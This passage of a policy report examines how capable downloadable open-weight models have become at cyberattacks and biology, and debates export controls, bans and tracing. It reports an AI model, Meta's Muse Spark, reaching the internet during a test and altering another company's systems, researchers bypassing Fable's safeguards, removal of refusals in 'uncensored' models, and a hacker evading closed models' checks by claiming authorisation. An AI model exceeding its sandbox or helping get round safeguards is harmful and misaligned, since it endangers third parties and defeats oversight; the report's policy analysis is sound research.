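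Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to describe a cheap open-weight competitor as dangerous. But testers without a rival model to sell have also found a large improvement. Irregular, an AI security company, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

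On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would become widely available in six to twelve months. Z.ai released the GLM-5.3 weights sooner than that, a little over three months after the prediction.

### What fits on a laptop

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, which take up 160 GB at four bits each. That is more than the 128 GB of memory in Apple's most expensive laptop. Vonk writes that GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. This is true for most people, but a four-bit copy should fit on a desktop with 512 GB of memory. It is unclear how well such a copy would build exploits. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at eight bits per parameter on data-centre processors. Rounding the parameters further might cause more errors, and one wrong memory address can ruin an exploit.

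In another session Vonk describes, Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working exploit chain in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This is good evidence that building exploits doesn't require the largest models, but a model called "Flash" isn't necessarily small enough to run on a laptop, as DeepSeek's V4 Flash shows.

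Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, can run on an ordinary laptop with 32 GB of memory when compressed to a 17 GB file, or about five bits per parameter (17 × 8 ÷ 27). It came out too late for the July assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and Anthropic's September figures cover only Z.ai's models. Its score on a general benchmark can't substitute for cybersecurity tests, since even two of those can rank the same models differently. GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but was far behind it at exploiting them.

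If the model size needed for a given ability halves every 3.5 months, the size needed to match GLM-5.3 would fall from 320 billion to 40 billion parameters in about ten and a half months. A model that capable would fit on a 32 GB gaming card in the summer of 2027. The halving rate comes from general benchmarks, and the size needed to build exploits may fall more slowly.

### What small models found in AISLE's tests

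The most direct evidence on small models comes from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. Within two days of the Mythos announcement, Fort tested whether cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic had showcased, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Three of the models would fit on a good laptop after quantization: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

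The main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system used on servers. One of its functions copied part of a network message into a fixed-size area of memory without properly checking that it would fit. Mythos Preview had found the flaw and built an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Fort gave eight models the faulty function, explained where its data came from, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight identified the flaw and rated it serious.

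A flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder to see because it depended on how the code compared very large numbers. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss worked out the whole problem, but none of the three laptop-sized models did, and Qwen3 32B labelled the code safe. In a third exercise, the models had to recognise that suspicious-looking code was harmless. Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b were right, while many larger closed models were wrong. Fort calls this pattern a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model's size and price don't reliably predict which security tasks it can do.

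Critics replied that Fort had done the hardest part for the models by showing them where to look. Mythos Preview had started with a large body of code and worked that out itself. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online forum discussion, compared the models' task to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not show open-weight models discovering the flaw and turning it into a weapon by themselves.

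The models also raised many false alarms. Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and gpt-oss-20b did so in all three of its runs. The rate may be lower on ordinary code, because a repaired function still resembles the faulty one. But even a 10% rate would produce about 100 false alarms in a program with 1,000 functions, only one of them faulty.

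AISLE then tried to answer the objection about isolated code by building nano-analyzer, a program that sends a model through an entire codebase. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token, repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw this way. *System Over Model, Tested*, an independent attempt to reproduce the result, ran the program on about 50 files with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, along with many false alarms.

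AISLE has a commercial interest in showing that the surrounding system matters more than the model, but its results still weaken the claim that only a restricted model could have recognised these flaws. A defender can have programmers check which of the reported flaws are real. An attacker with a small model would also have to check them, and the surest way is to try to exploit each one, which is the task where small models have shown the least ability.

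Fort asked the models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All seven in the published comparison, including the three laptop-sized ones, chose a sensible general technique. But a full attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, and the flaw left room for about 304. Mythos Preview had solved this by splitting its exploit across 15 requests. None of the seven proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, but Fort did not run any of them.

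Fort expects that small models would do better with tools, access to the rest of the code and repeated attempts. That is plausible, since Mythos Preview had all of these, but a model can also go wrong at many points while trying to build an exploit. On ExploitBench, even models with tools and up to 300 turns usually failed to get past V8's internal defences.

### Evidence on biological weapons

No comparable series of tests exists for downloadable models in biology. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison, though fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test provides very little evidence about whether the model's help would work.

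General science scores don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon either. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on the difficult questions in GPQA-Diamond, nearly matching Mythos Preview's 92.9%. But these questions are multiple-choice, and someone making a weapon has to carry out procedures and notice when they have failed.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted real laboratory tasks resembling stages of work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, while the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

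The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core set of tasks that the trial could easily have missed a worthwhile benefit. Still, the results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

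The models in the trial are too old for it to be a good guide to the best closed models of late 2026. The trial is more relevant to laptops, because small models match the benchmark scores of closed ones after roughly six to twelve months. A good laptop model in 2026 may reason about as well as the models in the trial, though it probably knows fewer obscure facts. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss is consistent with this, since even the larger version reached only about o3's level in biology.

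### Which red lines a laptop model has crossed

None of this evidence shows a laptop-sized language model crossing a developer's stated threshold for cyberattacks or biological weapons. No major framework treats recognising a flaw in code that someone else has selected as a red line. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, the level below Critical, if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of useful flaws. GLM-5.3's day of work on the browser comes close to that description. The small models in Fort's tests met only part of it, and did so unreliably.

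OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems and is much further away. Even GLM-5.3 has not been publicly shown to reach it. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have completed whole attacks in simulations, but both are large models, and the network Kimi K3 took over had no defenders. These studies did not test whether a 27-billion-parameter model could do the same on a weakly defended network.

In biology, the closest threshold is Anthropic's lower one, which covers significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. The trial's results are somewhat reassuring about novices. They are weaker evidence about science graduates, who might get more from the same advice because they can carry out the procedures and recognise bad answers.

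Models running on home computers have clearly crossed one red line, the legal ban on sexual images of children. Adapted versions of Stable Diffusion have been producing these images for several years. Running ExploitBench, which is public, on a compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B could remove much of the uncertainty about exploit-building at little cost. It would show whether a model that fits on a laptop can build even one complete exploit for V8.

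## Governments decide what to do about open weights, June to December 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's closed models, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide for more than two weeks. The export rules behind that order generally don't cover weights that a developer has already published. In August the White House reportedly left open models out of its new safety review. American officials considered restricting Chinese weights. China, the source of the strongest open-weight models, continued to allow their release. None of these policies distinguished models that run on a laptop from those that need a data centre.

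### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either one. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

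The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process for doing so.

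The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws when given the same work, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government had cut off access to something that people could already get elsewhere.

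On 26 June the department let a list of trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more coding requests that were harmless. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. All of these steps depended on the companies still controlling the weights.

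The legal basis was doubtful even for a closed model. The Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can legally count as an export, but only if the technology is "released" to that person. Someone who prompts Fable gets an answer and never sees the weights. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

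The government's best reply may be that access lets a foreign company distil the model. But under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, recover something like the source code from it. Harvard Law Review says it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued over the directive on 23 June.

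### Why published weights fall outside export law

The exclusion is in the Export Administration Regulations, the rules the department used against Anthropic. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology stops being subject to the rules once someone makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* relies on this provision to explain why most open-source software needs no export licence.

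Weights fit the provision well if their licence lets people pass them on. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner the weights before publication probably counts as releasing technology. Once the developer publishes the weights and can no longer control who has them, the rules generally don't apply.

Harvard Law Review connects the exclusion of open weights with the free-speech principle that people should have access to information. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives the practical reason that nobody can contain the weights' spread after publication.

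The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 exempted published weights from control. It also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A strong enough open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control or, in Goodman and colleagues' terms, raised the lower bound of controllability.

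The framework would have controlled some closed models built from open ones, but only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. The 2.5 × 10²⁵ figure is about four times the compute needed to train a 28-billion-parameter laptop model from scratch. The department promised a replacement when it abandoned the framework in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

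Commerce could narrow the exclusion for published software, and has done so before. Some published encryption software is still subject to the rules, as are files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun or its frame. The gun exception is the closer precedent, because it covers a file that is ready to use and dangerous in private hands. But an official can tell what a gun file makes by looking at it, whereas someone has to test a model's weights to find out whether they cross a capability threshold.

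### Where export law still has a hold

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish it. Under existing rules, the government can license sales of the chips used for training and restrict transfers of weights that a company has kept private. If it added an exception like the one for gun files, it could also require American developers to get a licence before publishing a dangerous model.

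Chip controls do the least to limit small models, because a company that can't buy enough chips to train the largest models may still have the roughly 2,000 needed to train one that runs on a laptop. Restricting private transfers helps more, because a stolen or leaked small model is as hard to recover as a published one, but it doesn't stop developers from publishing their models.

A publication licence would apply at the right moment, before the weights are released, but American law would have trouble reaching a company such as Alibaba, which develops its models in China. The 2025 framework claimed authority over closed weights produced abroad on controlled American chips, and Commerce could try the same with weights meant for publication. It would still need a way to make a Chinese company comply, and people would already have the weights by the time it imposed a penalty.

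Licences that depend on who receives a file also suit open-weight models poorly. An article on the legal website Just Security points out that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access. It adds that such controls do little about misuse at home. An export licence could keep a model from a foreign buyer and still leave an American criminal free to run it on a laptop.

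### A federal safety review that leaves out open models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that set up a review of the most advanced models before their release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the review was voluntary and gave the government no power to block a launch.

Officials showed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August. People who described it to Axios said that it applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed national security risks, but that it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House did not plan to publish the document, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*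 found that it was still unpublished in September.

Officials told the companies that they might extend the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) predicted that excluding open models from the review would become harder to defend if they caught up in cybersecurity. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 before the end of that month, and in Anthropic's tests the model was nearly as good at building exploits as Mythos Preview.

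MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, uses Meta's Muse Spark to show how odd the exclusion could be. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, sees no sense in testing 1.2 less thoroughly just because the public will be able to download it. MacCarthy also considers the review voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses may face export controls. The June directive makes that threat believable for a company with a closed model, but much less so for one that has already published its weights.

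The review would probably not cover a laptop model even if the word "closed" were removed from its definition, because the review, like the EU AI Act, compares a model with the most advanced ones. To include laptop models, it would have to define the models it covers by what they can do, whether or not better ones exist.

### The summer dispute over Chinese weights

A year earlier the administration had firmly opposed restrictions. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directed the White House science office, wanted the United States to export open-weight models rather than ban them. But by the summer of 2026, some officials were considering export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models. MacCarthy says they meant the restrictions as retaliation, because they believed Chinese companies had distilled closed American models without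 permission.

The measures could have stopped American companies from using Chinese weights, according to *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights. The chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association also campaigned for them, and MacCarthy thinks this helped keep open models out of the federal review.

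Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement that dri.es summarises. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. This is much narrower than a ban, but its scope depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. If it means close to the best closed models, a dangerous laptop model could escape testing. If it means able to do a particular kind of harm, the rule would cover small models too, and someone would have to find a cheap way to screen the many harmless ones.

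The proposed restrictions would have been a crude way to enforce a capability threshold, because a rule based on nationality would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but not an American model that could write working exploits. They might still have served their original purpose of punishing distillation, which has little to do with how dangerous the resulting model is.

### Would a ban work on a 17 GB file?

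MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea" but wants the government to ban particular models that fail a safety assessment, because otherwise, he argues, the assessments would have no force. To get a banned model, people would have to download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's servers, and both are subject to American law. The model would still be available on the dark web, but most businesses and ordinary users wouldn't look for it there.

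The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop "legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad still downloaded the model. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and sexual images of children even though some people break those laws.

Both arguments depend on the model's size, which neither man discusses. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is 17 GB when compressed for a laptop, and takes about 23 minutes to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second (17 × 8,000 ÷ 100 = 1,360 seconds). After that, the user needs neither Hugging Face nor a cloud company. The table compares the likely effects of an American ban on this kind of model and on one that only a data centre can run.

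| Person | Model that needs a data centre | 17 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| American business | Loses its cloud host and stops | Probably stops, to avoid legal trouble |
| Curious beginner | Can't run it without a host | Has to find an unofficial copy |
| Criminal who already has the file | Needs a host that ignores the ban | Carries on as before |
| Criminal abroad | Needs a foreign host | Downloads it from a foreign site |

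MacCarthy is mostly right about the large model, because most users depend on a host, and those who moved to a foreign one would at least have to pay someone and leave records. For the small model, a ban can restrict only downloads. His point about discouraging ordinary people still holds, as it did for the Stable Diffusion variants, because a beginner who wants to cause harm may give up if the first search finds nothing.

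But the businesses that a ban would most reliably deter were never the main danger. They use capable models to repair their own software, so a ban would take a tool away from defenders while many attackers kept it. Peng's objection is therefore stronger for a laptop model than for a large one. He still overstates it, because even a file that people can share in minutes may not reach everybody. A ban would also discourage reputable programmers from improving the model and building tools for it, which might leave criminals with an older and clumsier version.

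MacCarthy's comparison with guns is his weakest, because nobody can copy a gun for free. Abuse images are a better comparison because they are also files, but they have almost no legitimate users. A ban on a general-purpose model would make contraband of ordinary software that millions of people use.

The timing of the assessment matters more than the penalty. People download even the larger gpt-oss millions of times a month, so if a government took a month to test a popular small model and then banned it, a huge number of copies would already be on people's computers. MacCarthy's proposal works far better if the assessment comes before publication, because the government then has to stop one company from posting a file instead of searching for everyone who has it.

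Blocking the release of an open-weight model would be an exceptional step, and dri.es proposes two conditions for it. The release would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger rather than move it to another country. As of July 2026, the essay reported no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but described this as only a matter of time. The second condition is very hard for one government to satisfy. The US government could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous 27-billion-parameter model, but this would achieve little if a Chinese company published an equally capable one the following month. Blocking the release might still be worthwhile if defenders could use that month to fix their software.

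### Free-speech limits on licensing weights

Any American law that required permission to publish weights would soon face a First Amendment challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks a licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. This seems prudent, because if the government assumed that weights weren't speech and a court disagreed, the court could strike down the whole system just when the government needed it to stop a release.

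American courts have already defined protections against censorship before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and that the judge must rule promptly. The appeals court in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules of the 1990s for similar reasons. Under these principles, the government would have a fixed period to test a model before its weights were released. Officials would then have to let the developer publish the weights or persuade a judge to block publication.

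A short deadline might work, at least for cyber tests. The British and American institutes published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot put the model on its own service. Biological tests would be harder to finish in time, because a trial with people in a laboratory can take months. The government would also need to explain the danger to a judge without publishing instructions for causing it, but courts can keep some evidence secret.

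The June directive had none of these protections. Commerce sent it confidentially, gave Anthropic no details of its concern and put it into effect at once. A judge might accept this in an emergency when the government is restricting access to a commercial service, but a licence requirement for publication that worked the same way would be much easier to challenge in court.

Other legal routes have their own free-speech limits. The president can restrict foreign transactions under emergency powers, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from them. Legion LegalTech has already argued in a lawsuit that Fable and its answers qualify. Opponents of a ban on Chinese weights could make the same argument about a file of parameters, perhaps with more success, because the user receives the file itself. A separate order on foreign technology lets the government restrict imports that threaten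 American communications. Harvard Law Review calls this order a bad basis for restricting exports from Anthropic. It would be a better basis for restricting weights imported from China, but it wouldn't cover a dangerous model made in the United States.

### Who gains from restrictions

Large American developers have warned about open-weight models just as cheaper Chinese ones were taking some of their business. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, cites this as a reason to care about who writes the rules. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes the related claim that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, arguing that it rests on a misunderstanding of how markets create value. If the claim were true, companies that sell closed models would have even more to gain from limits on their free competitors.

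Secrecy makes the suspicion worse. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the large companies have read the federal framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Rules also cost a small company more in proportion to its income. Anthropic can assign a team to government testing, as it promised to do when Commerce lifted the June controls, but a developer with twenty employees can't.

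The defenders of open weights have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips to the many companies that run these models themselves. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese developers' strategy of giving the weights away and selling products and services around them with Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. The rules of mid-2026 hardly favoured the closed companies, since Anthropic lost its best product for more than two weeks over work that Moonshot's model could reportedly do.

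These interests are a good reason to prefer evidence from testers who sell neither kind of model. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.3, for instance, support the view that open-weight models had become much better at hacking. The same interests are also a reason to keep any restriction narrow. A rule against Chinese or open models as a group would send customers to the American companies that sell closed ones. Those companies would gain less from a rule against releasing any model past a stated threshold without adequate safeguards, particularly if independent testers decided which models had crossed it.

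### What China allows

Most of the companies whose open-weight releases matter here are Chinese, so a decision by the Chinese government could have more effect than an American ban. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights regardless of the risk.

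Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. Xi's next point was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source had already appeared in a 2017 national AI plan, before anyone had built a large language model. Webster reads the speech as part of a long habit of demanding both development and security, and concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open weights.

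China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to giving development and security equal weight. China also has unusually detailed censorship and monitoring rules for AI services hosted in the country. Those rules work through the company that runs the service, but someone who downloads Qwen in another country isn't using a Chinese service.

Webster has no doubt that the government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by law or by other means. It follows that officials did not consider DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. They also had reasons to allow the releases. Free models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring attention and investment to start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. Chinese companies are also short of chips, and customers who run a model on their own machines don't use the developer's chips.

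Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would change this policy. A dissident could run an open model privately, but would still have to reach people through platforms that check users' identities and monitor what they write. He adds that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The hardware point doesn't hold for a model that runs on a laptop, but the rest of his argument does, because the government controls communication much more tightly than computing.

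He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a change. When he wrote in August, the British and American institutes had judged the latest Chinese models well behind the leading American models at hacking. Z.ai then published GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking, and the government evidently allowed that release too. A Chinese hospital or power company is as exposed as an American one to an attacker who downloads such a model, so Beijing has a reason of its own to stop a sufficiently dangerous release. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December shows that at least one company was preparing to withhold some weights without waiting for the state.

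### Talks with China and bills in Congress

The United States and China had planned to begin talks on AI safety in September. MacCarthy hoped the talks would cover dangerous models, and thought the two countries could agree on narrow, technical subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They already work together against online scams and networks that trade in abuse images. For small models, the most useful agreement would require developers in both countries to run the same tests before publishing weights. Neither government would then have to inspect people's laptops, or ask its own companies to hold back a model that the other country's companies were free to release.

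MacCarthy also suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the American market, which would give Washington leverage over Chinese companies that sell cloud services or paid versions of their models in the United States. Washington would have less leverage over a company that only gives away its model weights, since that company has few American sales to lose.

The Remote Access Security Act was still pending in Congress in June. It would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to items covered by the export rules, a power the department had already claimed in its letter to Anthropic. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought the existing law didn't go that far. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The bill would give future orders like the June directive a clearer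 legal basis, but it would give the government no new power over published weights, because the export rules generally don't cover them.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill wouldn't cover a typical laptop model either, because training one takes less compute than the bill's threshold. A law based on Amodei's statement could cover one if Congress used test results to define which models are sufficiently capable. Legislators would also have to specify what happens when a model fails. The June executive order didn't specify this even for closed models. Ten days later the government settled the question with an export letter, which would have been useless against a model already on people's laptops.

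## What can be seen after a model has been downloaded

Governments need someone to observe how people use a model if they want to know whether restricting its release works or what harm follows from allowing it. Once a person has downloaded the weights and runs them offline, the hosting site and cloud companies can no longer see how that person uses them. A victim may later find traces of an attack, and the police may seize the machine. Reports of attacks that used AI rose sharply in autumn 2026, but they don't show how many attackers ran a model on a laptop.

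| Observer | Open-weight model on a company's servers | The same model on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting site | The download | The download, unless the user got a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud or inference provider | Account, payment and computing used, sometimes prompts and answers | Nothing |
| Victim or security firm | Traces of an attack | The same traces |
| Police | The provider's records and any seized machine | Only the seized machine |

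### Modified models on Hugging Face

Hugging Face can see how often people request a file and from which internet addresses. It can also see the modified copies that users upload and how they describe them. Most of this is public, so outsiders can count the copies too.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and found 11,598 "uncensored" models, whose safeguards someone had removed. The number created each month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of them, about one in six, under its content policy.

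The models were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 times each. The number of users must be far smaller, because one person or automated program can download the same file many times. A few models account for much of the total. The tenth most downloaded model was downloaded 2.6 million times, so the top ten together had at least 14% of all downloads.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the research company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original modified models and 8,164 compressed copies in formats that suit home computers, from January 2024 to early March 2026. About 89 originals appeared each month until late 2025, when a new tool automated the modifications, and about 338 a month appeared after that. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of the entries. At four bits per parameter, they take up 1.5 to 4 GB, which almost any recent laptop can hold.

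The originals and the compressed copies mostly came from different people. More than 1,000 accounts published originals, but three made 52% of the compressed copies. 10a Labs therefore sees these few accounts as the bottleneck in the supply. One of the three later disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, although copies survived elsewhere. Acting against such accounts could make modified models harder to find for a while, much as it did with abuse-image models, but other users could automate the compression.

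The studies give different counts of modified models, partly because they define the term differently. 10a Labs used a language model to sort its search results and didn't have people check a sample. 10a Labs also cites a third study, which counted 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so some models labeled uncensored still refuse a fair number.

These counts don't measure dangerous ability. Removing a model's refusals doesn't teach it to build exploits, and most of the small models in the studies were probably well below any developer's cyber threshold. The connection with harm is clearer for images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), modified open-weight generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated abuse images.

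Applications built on the modified language models give some idea of what people want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub and classified 411 of them, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or hacking. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses. These figures don't show how many people ran the applications or used them to attack anyone.

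### Tracing a copy to its parent

If testers found that a published model had crossed a red line, hosting sites would need to find its copies, including modified ones. The simplest method is to compute a hash, a short code that depends on every byte of a file, and look for files with the same hash. This finds only exact copies, so it would miss versions that have been quantized, a common way to shrink a model to fit on a laptop, because quantization changes almost the whole file.

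Uploaders often name the parent model in the description. 10a Labs relied mainly on this information to identify the origin of all but 6.3% of the entries it found. This works well when hobbyists cooperate, but someone who wants to hide a banned model can omit the parent or name a different one.

A more reliable method is to compare the models' parameters. Two models trained separately have largely unrelated parameters, even if their designs are identical, while a lightly retrained copy stays close to the original. The resemblance usually survives quantization too. Heavy retraining and merging several models into one both weaken it. 10a Labs found 547 merged models. The comparison doesn't work on distilled models, because they don't inherit the original model's parameters.

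Investigators who can't get the model's file can question the model and compare its answers with those of the model they suspect it came from, though models that learned from the same data can resemble each other without one being a copy. Some developers also train in a watermark, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt, but later training may remove it. Another kind of watermark is a statistical pattern in the text a model writes. Software on the user's computer usually adds this pattern, so the user can leave it out.

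Casper and colleagues list tracing among the open problems for open-weight models. Even a perfect method would identify only the parent model, not the person who downloaded it, because everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file. A company that sends each customer a slightly different file could trace a leak to one of them.

### What cloud companies know about their users

A company that runs an open-weight model for its customers receives their prompts and can keep them. A company that only rents out the machine knows who pays and how hard the processors are working, but the customer's own software handles the prompts. The rental company can therefore check customers' identities more easily than it can check what they do.

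In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the time President Biden left office a year later. The proposal would have helped investigators find a foreign customer after an attack. It did not cover American customers or require companies to report someone who only ran a small model.

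Resellers weaken identity checks because the provider sees only the reseller's account. Providers also can't always tell from the prompts whether a user is malicious. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker who used two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine requests and GPT-5.2 flagged one. The hacker had told the models that the targets had authorised the work, and a real security tester might have written much the same thing.

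Providers can also be wrong about which model they are running. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an intruder at the hosting company Prime Intellect replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with a copy that refused almost nothing. The two models scored the same on two tests of ability, so a host that checked only whether its model still worked well would have missed the change.

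### Traces of an attack

A victim can see what an attacker did to its systems, no matter where the attacker's model ran. Server logs record internet addresses and requests, and the attacker may leave programs behind. These traces can show that software directed the attack, but they seldom identify the model.

In July, a Chinese engineer published ARTEX as a free program for authorised security tests, and it was then used in many of the autumn 2026 attacks. It turns a general instruction into the steps of a break-in and has a language model carry them out. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that the tool has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, both closed and open-weight. A victim who finds ARTEX in a server log therefore can't tell from that alone which model the attacker used.

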